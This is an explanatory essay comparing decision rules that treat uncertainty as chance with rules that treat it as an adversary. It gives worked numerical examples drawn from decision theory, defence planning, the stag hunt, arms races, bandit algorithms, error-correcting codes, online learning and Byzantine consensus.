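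Herman Chernoff also objected that an option nobody chooses can change the recommendation. Suppose a farmer can plant barley, which earns 5 in any year, or wheat, which earns 9 in a dry year and 2 in a wet one. Barley's greatest regret is 4, in a dry year, and wheat's is 3, in a wet year, so she plants wheat. Then a neighbour offers her rice seed, which earns 9 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. Rice's greatest regret is 9, so she doesn't want it. But it raises the best possible result in a wet year from 5 to 9, which raises wheat's greatest regret to 7 and leaves barley's at 4. She now plants barley, although she has learned nothing about the weather or either crop.

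Savage also described a manufacturer of paper napkins deciding how much to spend on checking their quality. The answer depends partly on how customers will react to poor napkins. If the manufacturer can't study his customers, strict use of the minimax rule would lead him to leave the napkin business. Savage thought that in practice people use their own probabilities for how customers will react and reserve minimax for the napkins' quality, which they can sample.

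### Reasons to be cautious anyway

Giocoli reports that Savage, in a 1951 review of Wald's book, defended minimax regret as a compromise for a group whose members disagree about the probabilities. The group has no obvious reason to prefer one member's beliefs, but it can choose the act that minimizes the largest regret any member expects. Chernoff's objection is less serious here, because a new option may reasonably change a compromise if some members like it. The group still has to decide whose opinions are reasonable enough to count.

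Worst-case planning also gives up little when evidence is easy to gather. Savage observed that minimax is more attractive when a person can easily make many observations, since a large sample leaves less to be pessimistic about. This again assumes that she measures her results as regret. In the coin example, ordinary minimax ignores the sample, however large it is.

Savage called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure" in 1961 (quoted in Giocoli), and in his 1972 preface he listed minimax rules among his opponents' ill-founded methods. The older defence of minimax still has some force for someone who has no basis for a probability, because inventing one gives her no information. But it supports guarding against her own ignorance, not against an enemy. An enemy would exploit her weakest point, whereas an unknown but fixed process doesn't respond to her choices, so she has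 time to learn about it.

### Defending two sites

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares how a planner with limited resources should protect several sites against chance and against an attacker. It assumes that each unit of defence reduces the damage at a site by a constant amount. The best policy against chance is to concentrate on the sites where a unit does the most good, while the best policy against an attacker is to spread the units to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site.

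Suppose a strike on site A does 100 points of damage, less 10 for each unit of defence there. A strike on site B does 80, less 4 for each unit. The planner has 5 units, which she can divide as finely as she likes, and expects one strike. If she puts x units at A and the rest at B, the damage is

100 − 10x at A, and 80 − 4(5 − x) = 60 + 4x at B.

If lightning strikes each site equally often, the expected damage is the average of 100 − 10x at A and 60 + 4x at B, which is 80 − 3x. Every unit she moves to A lowers it by 3, so she puts all 5 there and expects to lose 65. An attacker who saw this would hit B, and she would lose 80. To do as well as possible against him, she makes the damage equal at both sites by solving 100 − 10x = 60 + 4x. This gives x = 40/14, or about 2.86 units at A, and she loses about 71.4 wherever he strikes.

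Minimax regret gives a plan between these. If she had known the strike would come at A, she could have limited the damage to 50, and if she had known it would come at B, to 60. Her regret is 50 − 10x if the strike comes at A and 4x if it comes at B, and the larger of the two is smallest when x is about 3.57. The last row of the table divides the units in proportion to the damage each site would suffer if undefended.

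| Plan | Units at A | Expected damage from lightning | Damage from an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | 5 | 65 | 80 |
| Minimax regret | 3.57 | 69.3 | 74.3 |
| Equalise the damage | 2.86 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Divide in proportion | 2.78 | 71.7 | 72.2 |

Treating the attacker as lightning raises the loss by 80 − 71.4 = 8.6, compared with 71.4 − 65 = 6.4 for treating lightning as an attacker. How much she should worry about each mistake also depends on how likely an attacker is. The proportional plan is not the best in either column. Golany and colleagues likewise found that neither of their solutions matches the proportional allocation that planners commonly use.

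The extra expected damage from the false alarm depends on how often lightning strikes each site. The planner who equalises the damage acts as if lightning will strike A with probability 2/7, about 29%. At that probability a unit does equal good at either site, so 2/7 is Wald's least favourable probability for this problem. If lightning did strike A that often, the false alarm would add no expected damage. At 50% it adds 6.4, and at 90% it adds 18.4, because the planner who concentrates would then expect to lose only 53.

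Equalising the damage can also be a mistake when there is a real attacker. It assumes that he wants to do the most damage by the defender's own measure. If he cares only about site A, perhaps because of what it stands for, he will strike there whatever she does. Putting all 5 units at A would then limit her loss to 50.

Planners who face both kinds of danger sometimes take an all-hazards approach, looking for protection that works against every kind of emergency. Zhuang and Bier (2007) objected that this approach does not explicitly account for how terrorists will respond and tends to favour emergency response over prevention. They proposed a model that divides a budget between terrorism and natural disasters, in which the attacker's effort depends on the defences. In the two-site example, an ambulance that could reach either site might be worth buying against either danger, but the planner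 would still have to decide where to put the walls.

### When the other party could be a partner

The planner's pessimism does not change the weather, so she loses only 6.4 by wrongly treating it as hostile. Pessimism can do more damage when the other party is a person who would have cooperated. In a version of the earlier stag hunt with higher payoffs, each hunter gets 4 if both go after the stag, 3 for catching a hare, and 0 for going after the stag alone. A hunter who follows maximin again chooses the hare, because it guarantees 3.

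Suppose two hunters each get 4 points for hunting a stag together, 3 for hunting a hare, and 0 for hunting the stag alone. A hunter who expects her partner to go after the stag with probability p should join him if 4p is greater than 3, so she needs to be more than 75% confident. If he would certainly have joined her, she loses 1 point a round by hunting a hare instead. He also loses 1 point if he hunts a hare, or 4 if he goes after the stag without her.

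Playing safe also affects what the hunter's partner does next. Once he has seen that she always hunts hares, he does best by hunting hares too. She then sees that he never goes after the stag, and concludes that she was right not to rely on him. The planner in the two-site example could discover her false alarm by counting where lightning strikes, but the hunter can't discover hers by watching her partner, because her policy has changed his behaviour.

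Minimax regret doesn't solve this problem. If she plays safe and he goes after the stag, her regret is 1. If she goes after the stag and he plays safe, it is 3. She can keep her greatest expected regret down to 0.75 by going after the stag a quarter of the time. But if both hunters follow this rule independently, each averages

¼ × (¼ × 4) + ¾ × 3 = 2.5,

which is less than the 3 they would get by always playing safe. Regret compares her acts while holding his fixed, so it has the same weakness here as ordinary regret did against the partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Neither rule takes account of the fact that two people who can talk, or who meet repeatedly, may be able to agree on the stag.

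### Learning from friends and foes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The standard model had a single learner in a world with fixed probabilities. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this model could only treat other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He replaced it with a model of two agents whose goals are directly opposed.

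His algorithm, minimax-Q, keeps an estimate Q(s, a, b) of the long-run reward when the situation is s, the learner does a and the other agent does b. It values each situation at

V(s) = max over P of min over b of Σ P(a) Q(s, a, b),

where P is the learner's rule for choosing among its acts, possibly at random. In matching pennies, the best P is an even mixture of heads and tails. In the stag hunt, it is always to play safe, because the formula contains only the learner's own rewards and gives the choice of b to an imagined enemy.

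Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, extended the method to agents whose goals are not opposed. The learner must be told which other agents are friends and which are foes. It uses the minimax formula for a foe. For a friend, it takes the maximum over both a and b, which assumes the friend will do whatever is best for the learner. In the stag hunt, a learner told that its partner is a friend hunts the stag, and gets 4 if the partner does too or 0 if the partner plays safe. The label takes the place of a model of the partner, and a wrong label produces a miss or a false alarm.

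A learner that isn't told which case it faces must allow for both. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, studied learners that see what others do but not what others gain. They found that most of the leading algorithms performed poorly in some important repeated games because the algorithms couldn't make profitable compromises. To make such compromises, a learner has to balance limiting its losses against acting on its current beliefs and taking calculated risks. In the stag hunt, for example, one failed attempt at the stag loses 3 points, which three later successes would make up for.

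The history of these models also gives some reason to doubt that a world without other agents is the natural starting point. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (ML Retrospectives), Littman recalled thinking he had generalised the single-agent model. He later learned that mathematicians had studied the game version, as stochastic games, in 1953, four years before the single-agent model appeared.

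### Precautions that create hostility

The hunter's caution made her partner cautious but not dangerous, whereas a state's caution can make its neighbour dangerous. A country that builds up its army for protection may frighten its neighbour into doing the same, and then has a better-armed neighbour to fear. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how policies that make one state more secure tend to make others less secure. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) discusses his "spiral model", in which states that want only security can still fuel competition and strain their relations.

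Suppose each of two peaceful countries keeps 2 units of arms in case the other turns out to be hostile, plus 0.8 units for every unit the other has. The first country starts with 2. The second responds with 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, so the first raises its total to 4.88. Their totals approach 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 units each. Without the 2 units of precaution, neither would have armed. If each wanted a full unit for every unit the other had, on top of those 2, the spiral would never stop.

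Each country could now point to its neighbour's 10 units as proof that it had been right to worry. This is worse than a false alarm about a coin, which anyone can discover by checking the record of flips. Here the countries' precautions have created the evidence that seems to justify them, and may have created a real danger too.

Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. In the calculation, a country needs fewer arms to offset each unit its neighbour has when defence has the advantage. If it needs 0.5 units instead of 0.8, the two countries stop at 4 each. If both build only fortifications that obviously can't be used for an attack, neither has to respond and both stop at 2. Geography and technology affect both conditions, so the same caution may be harmless between two islands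 but dangerous across an open plain.

Jervis also used the prisoner's dilemma to show that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, when exploiting the other side brings little gain, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Worst-case planning removes the last of these conditions.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt usually describe international conflict poorly, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences others have drawn from it. The arithmetic above is consistent with the second point, because the build-up stops early when each side reacts only weakly. It also assumes that both countries want only safety. If one of them plans to attack, the other's 2 units are a sensible precaution, and leaving them out would be a miss.

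### Fearing fewer things at once

A planner can keep some protection without preparing for everything, as even governments that face real attackers do. Nobody would recommend that a government spend its entire security budget on smallpox, however terrible an outbreak would be, because attackers may have no access to the virus or may fear that it would spread to their own communities.

Robust optimisation is a mathematical method for finding the best plan that works in every case within a chosen set. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called what the planner gives up for this protection the "price of robustness". They reduced this loss by limiting how many things the planner assumes will go wrong together.

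Suppose a van makes 100 deliveries, each of which takes 5 minutes on average but may take anywhere from 3 to 7. A driver who expects the average plans for 500 minutes. One who prepares for the worst at every stop plans for 700. Another driver allows for the full 2-minute delay at any 30 stops and plans for 560. If the delays are independent and each is as likely to be above the average as below it by the same amount, the probability that the round takes longer than this is at most

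e^(−30² / (2 × 100)) = e^(−4.5), or about 1.1%.

The driver has bought nearly all the protection for 60 extra minutes instead of 200.

The saving comes from having many stops, whose delays partly cancel out. With nine stops or fewer, the formula can't guarantee a risk as low as 1% unless the driver allows for a delay at every stop, which is the full worst case again. To reduce this problem, Michael Poss proposed in 2013 that the number of delays allowed for should depend on the plan. In tests on packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, his method reduced the value given up to protect against uncertainty by 18% on average.

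The number 30 means different things depending on what causes the delays. If a saboteur can delay at most 30 stops, 560 minutes is enough whichever stops he picks, and the driver needs no probabilities. If the delays come from ordinary traffic, the guarantee depends on their being independent, and a snowstorm could slow down all 100 stops together. So the driver needs to know either how many stops an opponent can delay or how strongly accidental delays are correlated.

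The planner with two sites can similarly narrow the range of cases she plans for. Suppose storm records convince her that lightning strikes A between 40% and 60% of the time. Concentrating all 5 units at A is then the best plan for every frequency in that range, and her expected damage is at most 68, compared with 71.4 if she equalises the damage. She can still apply maximin to the frequencies she considers possible, without accepting extra expected damage to guard against an attacker who doesn't exist. But a range based on storm records doesn't cover someone who chooses where to strike, and an attacker who saw this plan would hit B and cause damage of 80.

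## The price of guarding against an adversary in learning and communication

The planner's false alarm led to 6.4 extra points of damage, but that figure depended on the numbers in one example. In four areas of communication theory and computer science, researchers have analysed the same task twice, once with chance causing the trouble and once with an adversary causing it. They have proved limits on what anyone can achieve in each case, and comparing these limits gives a more general measure of how much is lost by guarding against an adversary.

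### Playing slot machines

Each round, a gambler plays one of two slot machines and sees only what that one pays, which is between 0 and 1. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slang name for a slot machine. Her regret is what the better machine would have paid over all the rounds minus what she earned. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) surveys the two extreme versions of the problem.

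In the first version, each machine's payments are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Suppose one machine pays 0.1 more than the other on average. Her expected regret is then 0.1 times the number of rounds she spends on the worse machine, and she needs to play it just enough to be confident that it is worse. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, does this in much the way that Hansen and colleagues' simulated sellers chose their prices. She plays whichever machine has the higher average payment so far after adding a bonus of

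√(α ln t / 2s),

where t is the number of the round, s is how often she has played that machine, and α is a constant she picks. Once she has played the worse machine about 2α ln t / 0.1² times, its bonus is less than half the gap between the machines, and she rarely returns to it. With α = 3 and a million rounds, that is about 8,300 plays, which cost her about 830.

In the second version, the casino is rigged. The owner knows the gambler's policy and sets what each machine will pay in each round. If her policy is deterministic, he can predict which machine she will play, make it pay 0 and make the other pay 1. After a million rounds she has earned nothing, while at least one of the machines would have paid her at least 500,000 if she had played it every round. UCB is deterministic, so a gambler who uses it here can have a regret of at least 500,000.

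She can avoid this by randomising, as the guesser did in matching pennies. In the Exp3 method, she draws a machine at random and notes its loss, which is 1 minus what it paid. She divides this loss by the probability with which she drew the machine, and records 0 for every machine she didn't play. For example, if she draws a machine with probability 0.2 and its loss is 1, she records 5. Her records are right on average, since 0.2 × 5 = 1, even though she sees only the payment from the machine she plays. She then makes each machine's probability proportional to e^(−η × its total recorded loss), where η is a small constant. For n rounds and K machines, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that a suitable η keeps her expected regret to at most √(2nK ln K), whatever payments the owner fixed in advance. If he reacts to her earlier plays, this measure of regret has the defect that policy regret was meant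 to correct.

| A million rounds, two machines | Random payments, gap of 0.1 | Payments set by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate without constants | (ln n)/0.1 ≈ 138 | √n = 1,000 |
| Proved upper limit | 832 (UCB with α = 3) | 1,665 (Exp3) |
| Proved lower limit for any good rule | about 68 | about 71 |

The lower limit of 68 is for machines that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and is exact only in the long run. At this length the growth rates differ by a factor of seven, but the constants reduce the difference between the upper limits to a factor of two. After a billion rounds the upper limits are about 1,250 and 52,700, so the difference in growth rates dominates.

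These limits don't directly show how much she loses from a false alarm, which means using Exp3 in an honest casino. A rough calculation that ignores the noise in her records puts her regret there at about 830. Later analyses of UCB with a smaller bonus bring its leading term down to about 70. She therefore loses roughly 760 over a million rounds from the false alarm, while she can lose 500,000 from the miss. Some newer algorithms come close to both growth rates without the gambler having to know which casino she is in.

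### Sending bits through a noisy channel

A sender wants to get a message across a channel that flips some of the bits. She protects it by sending a longer string, called a codeword, and the rate of her code is the number of message bits per bit sent. If the channel flips each bit independently with probability p, Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that reliable communication is possible at any rate below

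1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and at no higher rate. For p = 0.1 this is about 0.53, so 1,000 transmitted bits can carry about 530 bits of message.

Richard Hamming's model of 1950 instead lets an adversary flip any 10% of the bits. Suppose two codewords of 1,000 bits differ in 200 places. The adversary can flip 100 of those 200 bits, which leaves a string exactly halfway between the two, so the receiver can't tell which codeword the sender used. Random flips would hit about 20 of the 200 places, and the chance that they hit 100 or more is below one in 10⁴⁴. To be safe from the adversary, every two codewords must differ in more than 20% of their bits, which leaves room for fewer codewords.

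Edgar Gilbert and Rom Varshamov showed in the 1950s that a greedy method finds a fair number of codewords that are far enough apart. The sender picks any string as a codeword, crosses out every string too close to it, and repeats this with the remaining strings until none are left. This guarantees a rate of 1 − h(2p), or about 0.28 at 10% flips. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, describe this as the best guarantee still known for long binary codes. Later refinements don't change the rate. Yuan and Zhu (2026), in *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes*, multiply the guaranteed number of codewords in one important family by a factor proportional to their length n. For a codeword of 1,000 bits, a factor of 1,000 would add only about 10 bits of message.

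The drop from 0.53 to 0.28 is not entirely proven, because a better code might exist. But an upper bound from 1977, which Alrabiah and Guruswami have now tightened slightly, shows that no code can exceed a rate of about 0.47 against this adversary. At 10% flips, guarding against the adversary therefore reduces the rate by between 12% and 48% compared with random flips.

If an adversary can flip 25% of the bits, every two codewords must differ in more than half their positions, and only a few strings can meet that requirement. If there are M codewords and k of them have a 1 in some position, then k(M − k) pairs differ there, which is at most M²/4 of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs. Two codewords therefore differ, on average, in at most a fraction M/(2(M − 1)) of their positions. For codewords of 1,000 bits that must differ in at least 501 places, this allows at most 501 codewords, enough for about 9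 bits of message. Doubling the length adds only about one more bit, so the rate shrinks to zero as codewords get longer. With random flips at 25%, the same 1,000 bits could carry about 189 bits of message.

List decoding recovers most of this loss by asking less of the receiver. Peter Elias and John Wozencraft proposed in the late 1950s that the receiver could return a short list of messages that is certain to include the right one. Suppose the sender chooses 2⁵⁰⁰ codewords of 1,000 bits at random, a rate of 0.5. Roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ strings lie within 100 flips of any given string, so the average number of codewords that close to it by accident is

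2⁵⁰⁰ × 2⁴⁶⁹ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻³¹,

or about one in two billion. Random flips produce a string that has nothing to do with the other codewords, so they almost never cause confusion. An adversary can search for a string that does have a second codeword nearby. But each further codeword he wants nearby makes such strings rarer by another factor of about 2³¹, and he has only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings to search. He runs out at about 1,000/31, or 32 codewords, so a list of roughly that length is enough.

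The same count works for any rate below 1 − h(p). At a rate ε below this limit, the list needs about 1/ε entries, and *Exponential decay of intersection volume with applications on list-decodability* (2021) proves that this length is optimal. So the adversary barely reduces the sender's rate, as long as the receiver can choose the correct entry from the list.

Weakening the adversary also helps. If the sender and receiver share a secret, they can shuffle the bits in an order he doesn't know, so his flips land as if at random. *Optimal-Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (2010) describes this method, which allows rates close to 1 − h(p). According to the paper, a short secret is enough if the adversary's computing power is limited. *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors* (2009) gives codes that approach the same rate for a broad class of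 errors, which includes random flips but not everything a full adversary could do.

Haviv and Langberg (2011), in *Beating the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Online Channels*, prove that the sender can exceed 1 − h(2p) when the adversary must decide whether to flip each bit as it passes, without seeing the later ones. Their proof requires h(2p) to be below ½, which means the adversary flips fewer than about 5.5% of the bits, so it doesn't cover the 10% case.

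### Learning where a line falls

A fruit buyer accepts apples above a certain weight but doesn't reveal that weight. For each apple, a grower predicts whether the buyer will take it and then sees whether he does. All the apples weigh between 100 and 200 grams.

If the apples arrive at random, the grower learns quickly. She can predict that he will accept an apple only if it is at least as heavy as the lightest one he has accepted so far. She is then wrong only when a new apple is lighter than every acceptable apple before it. Since random apples are equally likely to arrive in any order, the chance that the t-th apple is the lightest acceptable one so far is at most 1/t. Over 1,000 apples she expects at most

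1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5 errors.

Now suppose the buyer picks the apples himself and wants her to be wrong. He hasn't settled on a weight limit, but his answers must all fit some limit. He first shows her an apple of 150 grams and does the opposite of what she predicts. If he rejects it, his limit must be above 150, so he next shows her one of 175 grams. If he accepts it, he next shows her one of 125. He continues this way, halving the range of possible limits each time. After ten apples the range is about a tenth of a gram wide, but some limit inside it still fits all his answers. If he can choose weights as finely as he likes, he can continue indefinitely, and she gets all 1,000 predictions wrong.

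The adversary can contradict the grower every time only if he knows her prediction before he answers. She can remove this advantage by randomising, but that helps less than it did in the casino. He can toss a coin for each answer and still bisect the range, so she will be wrong half the time whatever she does. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) gives this version of the argument.

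Two measures of complexity capture the difference between the two buyers. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of points that the possible rules can label in every combination. It is 1 for weight limits, because a buyer could accept or reject any single apple, but of two apples he can't accept only the lighter one. A low VC dimension makes a rule easy to learn from random examples. The Littlestone dimension is roughly the number of errors an adversary can force, and it is infinite for weight limits.

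The more precisely the adversary can choose, the more errors he can force. If the scales read only whole grams, he runs out of weights to show her after forcing six errors. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) gives the general figure for n possible points, a Littlestone dimension of log₂ n.

Smoothed analysis limits the adversary's precision in a different way. The adversary still picks the problem, but chance then disturbs it slightly. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced this analysis in 2004 to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under linear constraints, is fast in practice although it can be extremely slow on specially constructed problems. *Online Learning* (2011) applied the idea to learners like the grower.

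Suppose the buyer can choose roughly how heavy the next apple will be, but chance spreads its actual weight over at least a gram. The grower now bases her prediction on the midpoint of the range still in doubt, so each error at least halves that range. After 17 errors, it is narrower than 0.0008 grams. She can then be wrong only about an apple whose weight falls within it, and each apple has less than one chance in 1,000 of doing so. Over 1,000 apples she therefore expects fewer than 18 errors in total, compared with 1,000 before. If the buyer could aim twice as precisely, he would cause only about one more error.

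Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, proved guarantees of this kind for many other sets of rules. Their error bounds depend on the VC dimension, the size of the disturbance and another measure of the rules' complexity, and they stay finite even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Some early results showed that a good method exists without providing one. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) reports that this was true of the 2011 proof for linear rules, and that a later approach needed too much computation to be practical.

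The grower also has to know the reference distribution of the weights. Suppose the buyer plans to bisect using 1,000 particular weights. If the reference distribution puts equal probability on just those weights, none of his choices is more than 1,000 times as concentrated as that distribution. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* uses this to show that, if the reference distribution could be any distribution of this kind, he can still make her wrong half the time over 1,000 rounds.

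### Machines that crash and machines that lie

A bank keeps its ledger on several machines so that it can carry on if some of them fail. The machines have to agree on every entry. A faulty machine may crash, sending nothing more, or it may be Byzantine, departing from its program in any way. For example, a Byzantine machine might report a payment to Ann to one machine and a payment to Bob to another. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) credits Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease with introducing the problem. According to the paper, the well-known Paxos method uses 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f crashes, and PBFT, also well known, uses 3f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine machines. To survive ten failures, a bank therefore needs 21 machines with Paxos and 31 with PBFT.

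Both figures assume partial synchrony. In this model, messages may take arbitrarily long until some moment that the machines can't identify, after which every message arrives within a fixed time. Before that moment, a machine that receives no messages from another can't tell whether the other has crashed or is slow.

The extra f comes from how groups of machines overlap. If f of the n machines might never answer, the bank has to act once n − f have agreed to an entry, because no more may ever answer. Any two groups of n − f machines have at least n − 2f members in common. If machines only crash, one common member is enough, because it remembers the first entry and refuses a conflicting one, so n − 2f ≥ 1, or n ≥ 2f + 1. If f machines may lie, the groups need at least f + 1 common members to guarantee that one is honest, so n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

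Suppose a payment needs approval from two of three machines, one of which is Byzantine. If messages between the two honest machines are delayed, the Byzantine machine can join one of them in approving a payment to Ann and the other in approving a payment of the same money to Bob. Adding a fourth, honest machine and requiring three approvals prevents this. Any two groups of three share at least two machines, at least one of which is honest and won't approve both payments.

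The price depends on the timing assumptions. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) collects the proved limits, which give these minimum numbers of machines:

| Timing of messages | To tolerate f crashes | To tolerate f Byzantine machines |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on delays | No deterministic method is guaranteed to work | No deterministic method is guaranteed to work |
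| A limit that holds eventually | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| A known limit from the start | f + 1 | 2f + 1, with digital signatures |

When messages have a known time limit, a machine that misses it must have failed, so the bank no longer needs f spare machines to cover for slow ones. It still needs f more to outvote machines that send false messages. Signatures help because a machine can't alter a message it passes on without being caught.

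The bank can also reduce the number of machines it needs from 3f + 1 back to 2f + 1 by giving each one a small trusted component. For example, a tamper-proof counter that numbers every message would stop a machine from sending two versions of the same message. *Granular Synchrony* (2024) shows that when only some of a network's links are reliably fast, the machines can sometimes tolerate more failures than partial synchrony allows. The bank may also not need full protection. *Beyond One Third Byzantine Failures* (2015) considers machines that misbehave only in part, perhaps because some of their links are badly delayed. If the bank prepares for fewer machines that misbehave without limit, it can tolerate many more that misbehave in part. Randomising, which worked well in the casino, does not remove the one-third limit.

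This comparison separates chance from an adversary less cleanly than the other three do. 2f + 1 machines are already enough even if the crashes happen at the worst possible moments, and a Byzantine machine need not be controlled by an enemy. *Revisiting Optimal Resilience of Fast Byzantine Consensus (Extended Version)* (2021) calls a machine Byzantine if it takes a step its algorithm does not prescribe or stops too early. A faulty memory chip could make a machine send conflicting messages without anyone intending it. The bank pays for the extra f machines because of what a failed machine might do, whatever the cause.

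### Where suspicion is free

In all four settings, chance can do everything the adversary does, but it rarely does the most damage. A fair slot machine is unlikely to pay nothing every time the gambler picks it, random flips seldom hit enough of the bits that separate two codewords, and an apple hardly ever lands in the narrow range still in doubt ten times in a row. To do that damage, the adversary needs information and, in most cases, fine control, and most of the remedies take away one or the other. Randomising and shared secrets hide the information, smoothing makes his choices less precise, and signatures stop him from changing what others have said. List decoding leaves him as strong as before but asks for a less exact answer, a short list of possible messages instead of one.

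Guarding against an adversary adds little regret when chance alone can already produce cases nearly as bad as the adversary's. The logarithmic regret in the honest casino depended on a gap of 0.1 between the machines. If the gap is 0.0014, then even after half a million plays of each machine it is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference between their averages, so the gambler can't be confident which machine is better. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use gaps of about this size, √(K/n), to prove that every rule has a regret of at least √(nK)/20 on some pair of honest machines, which gives the 71 in the table. A guarantee that covers every possible gap must therefore allow regret that grows like √n, even in an honest casino. Exp3 guarantees the same growth rate in a rigged casino, apart from constants and a factor that grows very slowly with the number of machines. Guarding against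 rigging adds much regret only if the gap is large enough that the gambler could otherwise have found the better machine quickly.

The bank's machines are in a similar position when messages can take any length of time to arrive. No deterministic method can then guarantee agreement if even one machine might crash, so the bank loses no guarantee by also allowing for machines that send false messages.

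## Choosing and testing while unsure which kind of thing it is

Suspicion usually costs something, so a decision-maker who doesn't know what she faces has to weigh that cost against the chance that an opponent is there. Suppose the guesser in matching pennies faces either a coin that lands heads 70% of the time or a player who anticipates her, and let P be the probability that it is the player. Always guessing heads averages 0.4 against the coin and −1 against the player, so she expects

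0.4(1 − P) − P = 0.4 − 1.4P

a round. Guessing at random earns 0 against either. Always guessing heads is therefore better only if P is below 0.4/1.4 = 2/7, or about 29%.

The same calculation works for other decisions. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, each compared with the policy that would have been right. She should treat the thing as fixed if P × M is less than (1 − P) × F, which means

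P < F / (M + F).

| Decision | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Treat it as fixed if P is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that lands heads 70% of the time | 1 | 0.4 | 29% |
| Coin that lands heads 99% of the time | 1 | 0.98 | 49% |
| Two sites, lightning or an attacker | 8.6 | 6.4 | 43% |

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, a 1% chance of an opponent is enough to justify caution.

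The formula omits the possibility that the hider wants her to win. If there is also a 20% chance of such a hider, who will settle on heads, always guessing heads becomes more attractive, and the break-even chance of an opponent rises from 29% to 37%. P may also depend on her own policy. An unguarded warehouse attracts thieves who would have ignored a guarded one, so its owner should use the probability of a thief given that she leaves it unguarded.

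### Watching and probing

The guesser may be able to find out more before she commits. Suppose P is 20% and she has 100 rounds to play. If she guesses heads throughout, she expects 0.12 a round, or 12 in total. If she knew from the start what she was facing, she would expect 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 a round, or 32 in total. Information about what she is facing is therefore worth at most the difference, 20.

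She could watch for 20 rounds while guessing at random, then decide. Suppose the player shows heads half the time during those rounds. By Bayes' rule, she should then guess heads if she has seen at least 12 heads. The coin produces that many 89% of the time and the player 25% of the time, so she expects about 0.23 in each of the remaining 80 rounds, or 18.7 in total. Watching is worth it here, but if the game had fewer than about 41 rounds, she would lose more by watching than she gained.

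Guessing at random is a poor way to find out whether she faces the player or the coin, because the player then earns 0 on average whatever he does and has no reason to behave differently from a coin. If she guesses heads instead, he has a reason to choose tails. Suppose she guesses heads from the start and gives up only if the first three rounds are all tails. Against the player, she loses 3 before she stops. The coin lands tails three times in a row only 2.7% of the time, and otherwise she earns 0.4 a round from the start. She expects about 30.6 in total, close to the 32 she would expect if she knew from the start which one she faced.

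Passive observation is also weaker when part of the other side's situation is hidden. A poker player who folds doesn't show his cards, so an observer can't count how often he folds good hands. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) argues that existing methods fail to model even opponents who never change their strategy, including in small two-player games.

Probing has drawbacks. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), a leader moves first, without knowing what the follower wants, and the follower responds. The leader picks each move by combining how well it should do on current knowledge with how much information the response should give. But the follower may resist. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a learner that accepts a limited amount of regret to stop the other side from efficiently working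 out the learner's payoffs. Probing also shows the opponent something about the prober.

### AWESOME

Conitzer and Sandholm's *AWESOME* (2003) describes an algorithm that tests its opponents as it plays and switches to a cautious equilibrium strategy when they seem to be adapting. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium", where a stationary player is one that draws its moves from the same probabilities in every round.

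Before play begins, the algorithm computes an equilibrium of the game. It then plays its part of that equilibrium for a block of rounds, called an epoch, on the hypothesis that everyone else is playing theirs. At the end of the epoch, it compares how often each player used each action with the equilibrium probabilities. If every difference is below a threshold, it keeps the hypothesis and continues.

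Suppose the guesser uses this method with epochs that start at 100 rounds and a threshold of 10 percentage points. The 70% coin lands heads about 70 times, which is 20 points from the equilibrium, so she rejects the hypothesis. She now picks heads or tails at random and calls only that side for an epoch. Her new hypothesis is that everyone is stationary, and she tests it by comparing each player's frequencies in one epoch with those in the previous epoch. If the other call would have done much better against the latest frequencies, she switches to it. If she finds that somebody has changed, she forgets everything and starts again from the equilibrium.

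The algorithm applies these tests to its own moves too. If the guesser started with tails and switched to heads, her own frequencies would change, which would normally trigger a restart. She stops restarting once she happens to start with heads. These seemingly wasteful restarts keep several copies of the algorithm in step, since each copy restarts when the others do.

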